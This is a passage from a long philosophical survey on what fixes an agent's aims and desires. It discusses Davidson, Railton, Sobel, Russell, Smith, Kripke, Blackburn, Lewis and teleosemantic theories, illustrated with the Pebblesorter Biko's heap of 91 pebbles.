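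Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) points out that people who are tired, depressed or in despair can see that something would be good and have no desire to do it. Stocker describes a politician who once cared about suffering all over the world but now wants only to look after himself and his family, though he still believes that helping strangers would do good. This shows that we don't desire everything we think good, which doesn't quite contradict the guise of the good, the thesis that we desire only what we see as good. Stocker's examples of hatred are a more serious threat to the thesis, because people who hate someone often want to harm him and are attracted by the harm itself. A defender can say that they see the harm as deserved or expect to enjoy it. That is sometimes true, but in other cases we seem to add this explanation because the thesis requires it.

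### Acting against one's own judgement

Anyone who does one thing while judging that another would be better would be a counterexample to the stronger thesis that people always pursue what they think best. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that there are any such people. He says that no one who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one. Davidson, in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), describes a man who has just got comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. The man concludes that he would do better to stay in bed, since missing one night won't matter and getting up may spoil his sleep, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway.

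Davidson thought that three plausible claims seemed to conflict over cases like this:

- If a person judges that one action would be better than another, he wants to do it more.
- If he wants to do one action more than another, and believes that he is free to do either, he will do that one if he intentionally does either of them.
- People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that another would be better.

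Davidson kept all three by distinguishing two judgements. The man judges that, in light of all the reasons he has considered, staying in bed is better. But he also makes the unqualified judgement that goes with his action, that getting up is better. These don't contradict each other, since the first is only about what his reasons support. His fault is that he doesn't draw the conclusion those reasons support. Critics have objected that people can act even against an unqualified judgement, and can say "I shouldn't be doing this" without reservation while doing it. A smoker who knowingly lights a cigarette often seems to be acting this way, which Davidson's distinction doesn't allow for.

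The example is consistent with the guise of the good, because the man sees something good about clean teeth. But he also sees something good about staying in bed, so the thesis doesn't settle which of the two he is trying to do. The stronger thesis implies that he is trying to stay in bed, when he is obviously trying to brush his teeth. His judgement that staying in bed would be better gives him a reason to criticise himself, but it doesn't settle what he is trying to do.

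Plato may have come to accept that people can act in this way. In the *Republic*, Socrates argues that thirst is a desire for drink and not for good drink, and that when a thirsty person refuses to drink, a different part of the soul is holding him back. Many readers think that Plato gives up the view that all desire is for the good here. Barney doubts this, partly because Socrates later says that every soul does everything for the sake of the good.

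### What a better-informed self would want

If the real good settles what a person wants, he may want something that would never appeal to him, but if what seems good to him settles it, it is hard to see how he could be wrong. Henry Sidgwick suggested a middle position in *The Methods of Ethics*, that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to him.

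The best-known modern version is in Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach, and he has a craving for a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him worse. Clear liquids would soon put him right, but he has no desire for them. Railton's account of what is good for Lonnie has four steps:

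1. Start with Lonnie as he is, including his craving for milk.
2. Give him complete knowledge of his body, his mind, his history and his circumstances, along with unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about means. Railton calls the result Lonnie-Plus.
3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want Lonnie to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.
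4. Find the facts that explain this answer, such as the state of Lonnie's body and the effects of different drinks on it. These facts make clear liquids good for Lonnie, whether or not anybody imagines a Lonnie-Plus.

The third step is to ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, because the two have different needs. Lonnie-Plus already knows what a doctor would advise and how a detective novel ends, so he has no use for the advice or the novel, but he might still want Lonnie to have both.

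Lonnie can be wrong about his good, and thinking longer about the few facts he has might not correct him. But his good still depends on him. Railton thinks it would be intolerable if something could be good for a person but not attract him at all, even when he was rational and fully informed. Unlike Penner's account, Railton's doesn't give everyone the same good. A fully informed madman might still want his nuclear war, and the war might then be good for him. He would still not be morally right to start it, since Railton treats morality separately.

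Biko-Plus would know everything about the number 91. Perhaps he would be dismayed that the pebbles can be arranged in seven rows of thirteen, and would want Biko to scatter the heap. That would be some reason to think Biko had made a mistake. But one reader of the story guessed that many Pebblesorters would lose interest in heaps once they understood primes. If Biko-Plus had lost interest, he might want Biko to take up fishing, and that would not be evidence about whether a heap of 91 was the kind Biko was trying to make.

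### Whether one self could hold all the information

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how the better-informed self would learn what her possible lives are like. Descriptions aren't enough, because some experiences can't be understood until one has had them. Living each life in turn wouldn't always work either, because some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never known any other way of living. Somebody who remembers ten years in a modern city can't find out what that person's life is like by moving to an Amish farm.

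We could make her forget each life before starting the next, and give her back all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts there is any clear answer to how she would then react. She would have to compare lives she had seen from very different perspectives, and regaining all the memories at once might overwhelm her. She might also see her original self as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the original would be better off dead, which hardly anyone would accept as advice.

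Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that we can't add information to a person and leave the rest of her unchanged. What a person notices and enjoys depends on her character. A shy woman can't learn what a sociable life is like for a sociable person unless she loses her shyness, and then she no longer sees a quiet life as a shy person does. Rosati doubts that any single point of view could take in all of a person's possible lives. Even if one could, the person who held it might have changed so much that her original self would have no reason to care what she recommended.

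These objections count heavily against the claim that there is a fact about which whole life would be best for someone, as judged by a version of her who has tried them all. They matter less for Lonnie, who needs one fact about dehydration, or for Biko, who needs to see his pebbles in rows. We could require only the relevant information, but then we have to say what it is relevant to. In Lonnie's case, the natural answer is his aim of settling his stomach.

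### Why idealise?

David Enoch raises a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Normally we have a good reason to prefer judgements made in good conditions. If you want to know the colour of a wall, you look at it in daylight because daylight helps you to see the colour it already has. A theorist who thinks that our desires make things good for us can't give this reason, because on that view there is no independent fact about our good for the better-informed self to detect. She can say that without the extra information the theory would wrongly imply that milk is good for Lonnie. Enoch thinks this reply protects the theory from counterexamples but gives no reason that comes from the theory itself.

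Sobel answered in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that there is a reason of the right kind. When we want something, we want it as it really is, and we can't properly be for or against it if we have a false idea of it. Information lets Lonnie respond to milk, with its actual effects, instead of the soothing drink he imagines. It doesn't make him better at detecting a separate fact about his good.

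This reply works well for Lonnie. It is less clear that it justifies everything Railton adds, such as unlimited imagination, which might change what a person cares about as well as correct his idea of it. Enoch's question is also awkward for anyone using Lonnie-Plus to find out what Lonnie is aiming at. If Lonnie-Plus is a good guide because he sees more clearly what Lonnie was already after, then something else settled Lonnie's aim and Lonnie-Plus only provides evidence of it. If instead Lonnie-Plus's wishes settle Lonnie's aim, we need to know why a hypothetical person's wishes should have that authority.

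### Idealisations that disagree

An agent may also have many better-informed selves who want different things. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable relative to an agent if the agent would value it after some ideal process of learning and reflection. He finds the view attractive because it lets us be wrong about what we value without supposing that values exist independently of us. But we might call many processes ideal, and he sees no reason to expect them all to lead to the same values.

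Suppose a woman is wondering how much she owes to strangers. If she first reads a powerful book in favour of impartiality, she will come to find the case for family loyalty sentimental, but if she reads the case for loyalty first, she will find impartiality cold. Either way, she will know all the same facts and will have made no mistake in reasoning. Richard had the same worry about Bob and the bomb, since Bob's final opinion might depend on which corrections he happened to come across.

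Asking which process she would choose if she were better informed raises the same question again, because her better-informed self would also have to come from some process. We could instead count only what all her idealised selves agree on, and accept that there may be no answer where they differ. Or she could decide which of them to listen to. Carlsmith thinks that a person may at some point have to do this, and that it is partly a choice about whom to become. That may be good advice for her, but if she has to choose, then before she does there is no fact about what she really values, or at least her idealised selves don't supply one.

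### Lonnie's good and Lonnie's aim

Even if all these problems had solutions, Railton's account would identify what is good for Lonnie, as Railton intends. It doesn't follow that Lonnie is trying to get it. When he goes to look for milk, he isn't trying to find clear liquids. We can say that he is trying to settle his stomach and is mistaken about the means, but we know this because he already wanted to settle it. Suppose Lonnie-Plus would also want Lonnie to make peace with his father, whom Lonnie hasn't thought about for years. Making peace might be very good for Lonnie, but it would be strange to say that he had been trying to do it all along and failing.

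One could ask only what the better-informed Lonnie would count as success in what Lonnie is already doing. That is much closer to a question about his aim. But the answer depends on a fact about Lonnie that makes what he is doing one activity and not another, and the extra information doesn't create that fact.

The mother gave her two children equal help with their schoolwork. A better-informed version of her would presumably advise her to give more help to the child who struggled, and might give this same advice for either of two reasons. She might see that fairness, by the standard the mother was already using, required unequal help, in which case the mother had failed at what she was trying to do. Or, knowing how unhappy the struggling child was, she might care less about fairness and more about that child. In that case the mother had succeeded at what she was trying to do, but would have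 done better to try something else.

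## Aims as dispositions to act

When Lonnie looks for milk, he may want it only to settle his stomach, or he may also want it for its own sake. One way to tell is whether he would keep looking if his stomach settled by itself. He wants the milk only as a means if he would stop, and also for itself if he wouldn't. Some philosophers think that facts of this kind, about what an agent is disposed to do, settle what the agent is after.

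### Russell's behaviour-cycles

Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), defended an ancestor of this view, which relied on what animals and people actually do. Take a hungry animal in a cage with food outside it. On Russell's account, three things happen:

1. The animal has sensations with a property that Russell calls discomfort. They cause movements that are likely to bring the discomfort to an end.
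2. The animal keeps moving until some result stops it, in this case reaching the food and eating it.
3. The discomfort ceases, the animal's sensations become pleasant, and it stays quiet for a while.

Russell calls the series of movements a behaviour-cycle. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing about this quiet state, and the animal desires that result for as long as the cycle lasts. According to Russell, discomfort drives the animal throughout, although it looks as if the animal had the food in mind from the start. He thought his definitions fitted human beings too, although people also have beliefs about what they want, and these beliefs form part of a conscious desire.

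People can be wrong about their own motives. Russell describes people who say that they punish wrongdoers in order to reform them. He thinks that they really have an impulse to hurt people they hate, and that believing in reform lets them act on it. His evidence is that criminal law has always been harsher than a wish to reform criminals would have made it. He doesn't accuse the punishers of lying, and he thinks that even "self-deception" is often the wrong word, because most of them have just never discovered their vindictiveness, as they might never have discovered a theorem in mathematics. Russell concludes that we find out our own motives in the same way as other people's, by observing what we do and inferring the desire behind it, and that we should do this as objectively as we study the motions of the planets.

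Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, traces this distrust of introspection mainly to psychoanalysis. The First World War had already persuaded Russell that people liked destruction even more than money.

Russell therefore allows a great many sincere avowals to be false, which Wright thought impossible. But the harshness of the law is weak evidence of the punishers' aim. They may have sincerely wanted reform and wrongly believed that harsh treatment would bring it about. We would learn more from knowing whether they would have stopped if they had lost that belief.

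### The punch in the stomach

Suppose I want to eat an apple, but someone punches me in the stomach and I lose my appetite. Wittgenstein objected that, on a theory like Russell's, the punch must be what I originally wanted, since it ended my wanting.

Griffin points out that Russell had used much the same argument in 1913, against the philosopher William James's theory of knowledge. In Russell's example, a man who wants to be with his dog sets out to look for it in the next street, and on the way falls into a coal-cellar into which the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but he didn't know where it was. Griffin changes the example so that the dog isn't in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so on Russell's later theory the man seems to have wanted to fall into a coal-cellar.

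Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, thinks Russell could deal with the punch itself. A desire can end without being satisfied, as when you give up hope of having spaghetti carbonara tonight. Baumann suggests that a desire is satisfied only if the agent's own behaviour, prompted by the original discomfort, ends it in a way that is pleasant or a relief. The punch doesn't meet these conditions, nor does a drug that somebody secretly puts in your coffee to make you happy.

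A more serious difficulty is that Russell's account doesn't allow a desire to be satisfied without being fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when what is desired comes about, and satisfied when the wanting stops in the pleasant way Baumann describes. In Baumann's example, Annie wants a ham sandwich. If she eats one and is still hungry, her desire is fulfilled but not satisfied. If she has a cheese sandwich instead and it contents her more than ham would have, her desire is satisfied but not fulfilled. For Russell, whatever satisfied her was what she wanted, yet we often say that someone wanted one thing and was happy with another.

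Biko was happy with his heap of 91, which is presumably why he stopped building. So by Russell's definition, he got what he wanted. But people who think Biko made a mistake accept that he was satisfied and still deny that his desire was fulfilled, a distinction Russell's theory doesn't make.

### Tendencies and accidents

Russell did say that the movements in a behaviour-cycle *tend* to cause a certain result. Griffin considers whether this could save the theory, since searches for apples don't tend to end in punches, but he finds two problems. First, to work out how apple searches tend to end, we must already know which movements are apple searches, and we were supposed to learn that from the theory. Second, some agents are incompetent. If a police force hardly ever catches anyone, its efforts tend to end with the criminals getting away, so the theory implies that it wants them to get away.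 The problem is even worse for inventors of perpetual motion machines, because none of them has ever succeeded.

Russell also allowed for accidents that interrupt a cycle before it reaches its purpose. Suppose a man picks up a bottle, and it slips from his hand and smashes. We call this an accident because we know he wanted a drink. But if we knew only how he and the bottle moved, we couldn't rule out that he wanted to drop it. Similarly, a man who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple may behave exactly like a man who wanted an apple from the start.

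The obvious difference between the two men is that one would have taken a banana if there had been any. Griffin thinks Russell would have refused to appeal to what someone would have done, because such appeals go against the naturalism of his later philosophy. Later philosophers have mostly been more willing to make them.

### What Baumann keeps from Russell

Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein that the content of a desire is what would fulfil it, but thinks Russell noticed something Wittgenstein missed. It sounds paradoxical to say "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me" if this means the apple won't satisfy me in any way. Baumann's explanation is that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes that getting it would be satisfying to some degree. A reluctant addict breaks this rule because he believes that he wants the drug but also that, all things considered,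 taking it won't satisfy him.

This is a sensible account of how experience bears on desire. If ham sandwiches keep leaving Annie hungry, she has a reason to stop wanting them, but she wasn't wrong to say that she had wanted them. The rule is less convincing for desires about things a person will never experience. A woman may want her grandchildren to be happy long after her death, without expecting their happiness to bring her any relief. Baumann sometimes calls an outcome "choice-worthy" as well as satisfying. That would cover the grandmother's desire, but an outcome can be worth choosing without producing anything like the quiet state of Russell's well-fed animal.

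### Being disposed to bring something about

If you believe a door is shut and then see that it is open, you normally stop believing it is shut. If you want the door shut, you still want that when you see it open, and you are likely to shut it. Michael Smith used this contrast between belief and desire in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, given one's beliefs. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls Smith the most prominent contemporary defender of the Humean view, on which no belief moves anyone to act without a separate desire.

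Smith's account handles the cases that troubled Russell much better. The incompetent police officers want to catch criminals because they are disposed to do whatever they believe will catch criminals, even when it fails. The man who wanted an apple would not have asked for a punch, even if he had known it would end his hunger. If Russell's punishers would stop punishing once they became convinced that it reformed nobody, it seems that reform really was their aim. Anscombe used a similar test in her example of the man at the pump.

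The account also covers desires that never lead to action. Baumann mentions wanting to travel to Paris from far away, within ten minutes and at little cost. Nobody acts on this desire, but someone who has it would accept a credible offer, just as a glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. It is harder to say what someone is disposed to do if he wishes he had been kinder to his late father. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Smith, he responds to cases of hoping and wishing by replacing "desire" with the broader term "pro-attitude". According to the notes, though, if anything that gets us to act counts as a desire, it becomes trivial that we have one whenever we act. Wishes about the past are less of a problem for an account of aims, because nobody is trying to change the past.

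Some philosophers also doubt that a disposition alone is enough for an aim. They cite Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing good in doing so.

Smith's account allows for mistakes about means, because the disposition depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be false. Mistakes in performance are harder for it to explain. The woman who tapped her manager's name was disposed to message her sister. But given the size of her thumbs and the layout of her phone, she was also disposed to hit the wrong name occasionally. An account of aims has to explain why only the first disposition shows what she was trying to do.

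### Dispositions to get it wrong

Kripke generalised this difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57. Asked to add 68 and 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. Her past sums all fit both functions, so we can't tell from them which she meant.

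One reply is that she was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems for this reply, one of which concerns error. Suppose a man always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked to add 19 and 19. We want to say that he is trying to add and getting it wrong. But if his dispositions settle what he means, he means a different function, one for which 28 is the right answer, and he has made no mistake.

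The argument isn't only about words. If someone wants to smoke a particular brand of cigar, smoking another brand doesn't fulfil his desire, so something must make it a desire for the first brand. We can therefore ask the same question about Biko. Suppose that he accepts heaps of 23, would reject a heap of 90, and is disposed to accept heaps of 91 whenever he builds or sees one. Here are two aims that he might have:

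| Size of heap | What Biko is disposed to do | If his aim is "prime" | If his aim is "prime or 91" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | accept it | he is right | he is right |
| 90 | reject it | he is right | he is right |
| 91 | accept it | he is mistaken | he is right |

"Prime or 91" matches everything he is disposed to do, while "prime" matches only if we count his acceptance of 91 as a mistake. A simple dispositional account gives us no reason to count it as one, so it implies that his aim was "prime or 91". For any agent, we could likewise list everything it is disposed to accept and say that its aim was to get something on the list, and then no agent would be mistaken in accepting anything.

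It might help to know whether Biko would also have accepted 49 and 77, the only other composite sizes below 100 that aren't divisible by two, three or five. If he would have accepted both, his dispositions would fit the simpler rule discussed earlier, on which only those three divisors matter. If he would have rejected both, his acceptance of 91 would look more like a lapse, though calling it a lapse already means preferring a tidy aim to one that fits his dispositions perfectly.

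David Lewis thought that we are entitled to this preference. In a passage quoted in the Encyclopedia, he argues that adding is a more eligible thing to intend than "quadding" because someone who adds does the same thing however big the numbers get, while someone who quadds has to switch to something else. By the same reasoning, "prime" is a more eligible aim than "prime or 91". The philosopher Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's suggestion also gives less help in choosing between "prime" and the rule about twos, threes and fives, since that rule has no exception tacked on. And if eligibility does settle Biko's aim, it is something added to his dispositions.

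Another problem Kripke raises is that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and some heaps are too large for any Pebblesorter to check. So nothing Biko would do could distinguish "prime" from an aim that differs from it only for enormous heaps. Simon Blackburn, in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay before it got there. Boghossian answers that the glass would still be the same sort of glass there, whereas a person would need a vastly larger brain to do such sums. With that brain she could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but this doesn't show that she now has the ability to be world champion. Boghossian seems right, but this matters little in Biko's case, because Biko could easily have checked 91.

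### Under ideal conditions

A defender of dispositions could say that an agent's aim depends only on what it would accept under ideal conditions, when nothing is interfering with its judgement. In those conditions Biko might have rejected 91.

We then need to know which conditions are ideal. If they are the ones in which Biko correctly tells prime heaps from others, he will reject 91, but only because we chose the conditions to suit primes. Someone who thought Biko's aim was "prime or 91" could choose the conditions in which Biko is best at recognising those heaps, and Biko would then accept 91. Each side would be using its view of the aim to pick the conditions that are supposed to settle the aim.

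Giving Biko more information and letting him decide doesn't easily avoid the circle. A Pebblesorter could show him that 91 pebbles make seven rows of thirteen, that they make a heap of 90 with one left over, or that all his friends admire the heap. Any of these might affect what he does next. We think the first shows him his mistake because it bears on whether 91 is prime. It is hard to explain why only the first counts without mentioning primes. The same problem arose when we asked which information about Lonnie was relevant.

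Some philosophers compare errors to cases where something prevents a disposition from showing. A fragile glass packed in foam doesn't break when you drop it, but it is still fragile. Likewise, perhaps Biko was disposed to accept only prime heaps, and his poor grasp of sevens got in the way. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that this comparison fails because, in every case, at least some of what interferes with an agent's following a rule is relatively permanent and part of the agent. Biko's trouble with sevens is as much a part of him as his success with threes, unlike the foam, which can be removed from the glass.

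### Warren's normal situations

In *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), Jared Warren tries to define suitable conditions without mentioning what the agent means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his proposal using a woman called Jones. A situation is normal for Jones if nothing outside or inside her is interfering with her general mental functioning, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-bending chemicals in the air. She means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, she is stably disposed to answer with the sum. "Stably" means that as she answers more questions, the ratio of answers that aren't the sum to answers that are tends towards zero.

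This deals well with occasional errors. A tired Pebblesorter who miscounts, or a woman who now and then taps the wrong name, can still have the aim that fits their conduct nearly all the time. Warren also avoids the circularity, because we can tell whether someone is drunk without knowing what she is trying to do.

The Encyclopedia objects that Jones could satisfy the whole description and still mean some other function, in which case she would be answering wrongly every time she gave the sum. To rule this out, Warren would apparently have to add that in normal situations she means addition, which would make the account circular again. This objection isn't decisive, because Warren is proposing that to mean addition just is to have this disposition. If he is right, Jones couldn't have the disposition and mean some other function.

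Biko's case raises a different problem, because he was presumably sober and rested when he accepted 91. Suppose he checks only whether a size is divisible by two, three or five. Just over a quarter of all sizes pass this check, however large the heaps get, while primes become rarer, so the share of his verdicts that are wrong about primes never shrinks towards zero. By Warren's test, he therefore wasn't after primes. Now suppose 91 is the only composite number he accepts. If we count his verdicts across all sizes, a single exception makes almost no difference, so both "prime" and "prime or 91" pass Warren's test. If we apply the test to each size separately, only "prime or 91" passes, because he accepts 91 every time. Either way, an error that Biko would reliably make with a clear head never counts as a mistake.

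### Taking an answer back

Blackburn thinks Kripke overlooked our dispositions to withdraw answers and replace them. He suggests that an answer fits what someone means if she is disposed to give it and to keep it after investigation. For sums too long for her, the answer that fits is the one she would accept if she repeated her usual procedures often enough.

Blackburn compares two physically identical calculators. The makers of one wanted it to add, but a hardware fault makes it give some wrong answers. The makers of the other designed it to give exactly those answers. Only the first is malfunctioning, and the only difference is what the makers intended. If people were like these calculators, nothing about Biko himself could make 91 a mistake. But people often change their answers when they recheck them, which may show what standard they were using.

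This separates the two aims in the table. If Biko was aiming for prime heaps, we would expect him to scatter the heap on seeing seven rows of thirteen. If he was aiming for heaps that are prime or contain 91 pebbles, the rows wouldn't bother him, and he might say he had always known 91 was a special case. Blackburn argues that people who secretly follow a bent rule would differ from the rest of us in many such ways. He imagines a bricklayer whose foreman tells him to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to a thousand and four at a time after that, he may object at once, perhaps because he can't carry four bricks.

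Blackburn's reply goes further than Warren's, because it allows Biko to have been sober, careful and delighted with his heap, and still wrong. But it may apply better to numbers than to other things. The thesis *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation*, which adapts Blackburn's suggestion, argues that with many ordinary words nobody could coherently be disposed to make systematic mistakes. It is easy to see how someone could be wrong for a lifetime about whether 91 is prime, since working it out takes several steps. It is harder to see how someone could mean red by "red" and always misapply the word in good light.

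Like the test that Richard criticised, the reply can't allow for someone who is stubbornly wrong about his own aim. Dispositions to withdraw an answer can also go wrong. A nervous Pebblesorter might scatter a heap of 23 whenever an important person frowned at it, and he might never go back to that answer. We don't want to conclude from this that 23 fell outside his aim. Blackburn could say that a frown isn't an investigation, but then he would have to say what an investigation is without assuming what the Pebblesorter was trying to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about Blackburn's use of the word "procedures", since using a procedure already seems to be following a rule.

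Blackburn himself concedes that dispositions can't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule one has adopted, though he thinks they can provide standards for selecting which function someone means. This was Kripke's third problem, that dispositions determine what someone *will* answer when we wanted to know what she *should* answer. The concession matters less for an account of aims than for an account of meaning. If Biko's dispositions select "prime", then his heap fell short of his aim, whether or not he was obliged to stick to that aim.

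A more important problem is that several dispositions could lead Biko to scatter his heap of 91 pebbles. Suppose he would scatter it if he saw it arranged in seven rows of thirteen, and also if he heard that a rival had built one just like it. Only the first disposition would suggest that he was never aiming for 91. Since both lead to the same act, we can treat them differently only by considering what would happen in his mind before he scattered the pebbles.

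## Aims as functional roles in a mind

If Biko scattered his heap on seeing the seven rows of thirteen, he would do it because he wanted a correct heap and now believed that this one divides evenly. If he scattered it on hearing about his rival's copy, he would do it out of envy. Functionalists think that such differences settle what an agent wants. On their view, a state of mind is a desire for something because of its functional role, which includes what causes it and what it causes together with beliefs and other desires.

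David Armstrong defended an early version of this view in 1968. As *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) explains, he conceded a good deal to the behaviourists, who had tried to define states of mind by outward conduct. On his account, we still pick out a state mainly by the behaviour it produces. But the state itself is something inside the agent that causes the behaviour, and science can find out which brain state it is.

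### Lewis's detective

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a story about a murder to explain how to define such states. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard the names X, Y and Z, but they understand them, because each name refers to whoever fits the detective's description. If the guests learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

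Lewis treats words like "belief" and "desire" in the same way:

1. Collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how perceptions, states of mind and movements cause one another. For example, someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen tends to go to the kitchen.
2. Join them into one long statement, T, and replace each word for a state of mind with a variable. The result, T[x₁, x₂, …], mentions only perceptions, movements, causes and some unnamed states.
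3. Define the states of mind as the one set of states that makes T true.

Desire and belief each help define the other, but the definition isn't circular because its final form uses neither word. The choice theorist needed Romeo's beliefs to work out his preferences, whereas Lewis's method defines beliefs and desires together.

The states don't have to fit the platitudes perfectly. If the detective says 11:17 when he should have said 11:37, his story is strictly true of nobody, but X is still Plum. Likewise, our platitudes about desire may pick out a state even if a few of them are false. But if two sets of states fitted the platitudes equally well, Lewis would be inclined to say that our words for states of mind named nothing.

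Wanting something and believing that you want it are different states with different roles, so people can be wrong when they say what they want. Lewis doesn't insist on this, and points out that we could make it an essential part of the theory T that people never believe they are in pain when they aren't. If someone then had the state we would otherwise call the belief without the state we would otherwise call pain, he would count as having neither, and no other states of mind. That may be tolerable for pain, but the same requirement for desires would be absurd, since the man who makes excuses for not ringing his brother plainly has a mind.

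Inner causes matter when outward dispositions are misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes an example from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, as Smith's account of desire requires, but he doesn't want one. A functionalist can distinguish this disposition from a desire because the player's belief causes the serve by making him nervous, not by combining with a desire as beliefs do when people act on purpose.

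This explains what makes a state a desire and not a belief or an attack of nerves. Explaining what makes it a desire for prime heaps is harder, because the inner state that leads Biko to build heaps of 23 and 29 also leads him to build heaps of 91, which is not a prime number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that if a thing's role consists of its actual dispositions, it can never malfunction, because its role can't include anything it isn't disposed to do. Functionalists, including Lewis in later work, have therefore often spoken of a state's normal role, but they then have to explain what makes a role normal.

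### What selection favoured

A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too diseased to secrete any. Many philosophers of biology hold that it has this function because natural selection preserved earlier pineal glands for secreting melatonin. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau apply the same idea to the mind. On their view, a desire is for whatever result it has the biological function of bringing about, even if it never does.

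The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. But suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, which explains why he is still gripping, but letting the current through is not the grip's function. Later theorists avoid this result by requiring a history of selection.

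This view allows an agent to be mistaken in more ways than any simple list of dispositions does. If Biko's desire had the function of producing prime heaps, then his heap of 91 was a failure, even if he would have defended it to his death and everyone he knew would have agreed with him. The view also handles the case of the tennis player, since causing double faults isn't the function of a belief about them.

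But it is often unclear which result selection favoured. Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. If the magnets have the function of leading the bacteria away from oxygen, swimming up is a mistake. If their function is to follow the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Selection favoured both results, because the magnets led the bacteria away from oxygen by following the field.

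The Pebblesorters' history is ambiguous in the same way. Among heaps of more than one pebble, the test for primes and the rule about twos, threes and fives first give different results at 49. If Biko's ancestors or teachers dealt only with smaller heaps, then whatever made them keep the habit of accepting 7, 23 and 29 favoured both standards equally.

Dretske once answered that a creature represents the more distant result only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Suppose an animal could learn to avoid oxygen by following a magnetic field, then by avoiding light, then by some smell. No list of these signals would cover everything it might learn, and what they have in common is that they lead away from oxygen. This suggestion helps with Biko. If he had learned to check for threes and then for fives, and would have gone on to sevens and elevens once he met heaps that required them,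 that would be a reason to think he was after primes. But as Barry Loewer pointed out, an animal learns only finitely many signals before it dies, so Dretske's answer may have to rely on what the animal could have learned. Dretske later dropped the requirement that representation involve learning, partly because some perceptual abilities seem innate.

### What ends a desire and reinforces it

Jamie Whyte defines a desire by what counts as success. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, divides his theory into three steps:

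1. Some desires are basic. A basic desire is for the outcome that ends it and also makes the agent more likely to do the same thing the next time it has that desire. If you want chocolate and find some in the fridge, getting chocolate ends the desire and teaches you to look in the fridge.
2. A belief is true in whatever circumstances would guarantee that the actions it causes, together with a desire, fulfil that desire.
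3. Any other desire is for whatever its actions would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. A wish to be cremated needs this treatment, because nobody learns anything from having it fulfilled.

The first step improves on Russell's view that a desire is for whatever brings it to a quiet end. A glass of sour milk may end your hunger, but it won't encourage you to drink sour milk the next time you are hungry. Wittgenstein's punch in the stomach may also end your hunger without encouraging you to seek another.

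Whyte saw that an outcome can still reinforce an action without being what the agent wanted. Suppose a woman wants real cherries, because she thinks they are healthier, and eats imitation ones that taste the same. Her desire ends, and she goes back to the same shop next week, but she hasn't got what she wanted. Whyte therefore added that an outcome satisfies a desire only if it would go on having these effects however much the agent's perception improved. If the woman could tell the difference, imitation cherries would no longer end her desire. Anandi Hattiangadi replied that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what the agent wants. An ability to perceive subatomic particles seems irrelevant here only because we already know that the woman wants cherries. An improved sense of taste might also make her fussier about cherries, which would change her desire rather than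 reveal it.

Chandler objects that the steps can't be taken in order. A belief that there is money in the drawer can combine with a basic desire for chocolate, but also with a wish to provide for one's distant descendants. We can use the second step to work out what the belief is about only if we already know what would fulfil every desire it can combine with, including that wish. But the third step was supposed to use the belief to explain the wish. And if a belief combined only with basic desires, it couldn't help to explain any others. Whyte might answer that we should work out the contents of all these states together, as Lewis does with his variables, but he would still have to show that the remaining constraints allow only one answer.

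Chandler also doubts the third step, because when an agent's beliefs are true, its action often guarantees many results it doesn't care about. For example, if you turn on the light to find the kitten and are right about where the switch is, you will also startle the fish, whether or not you care about that.

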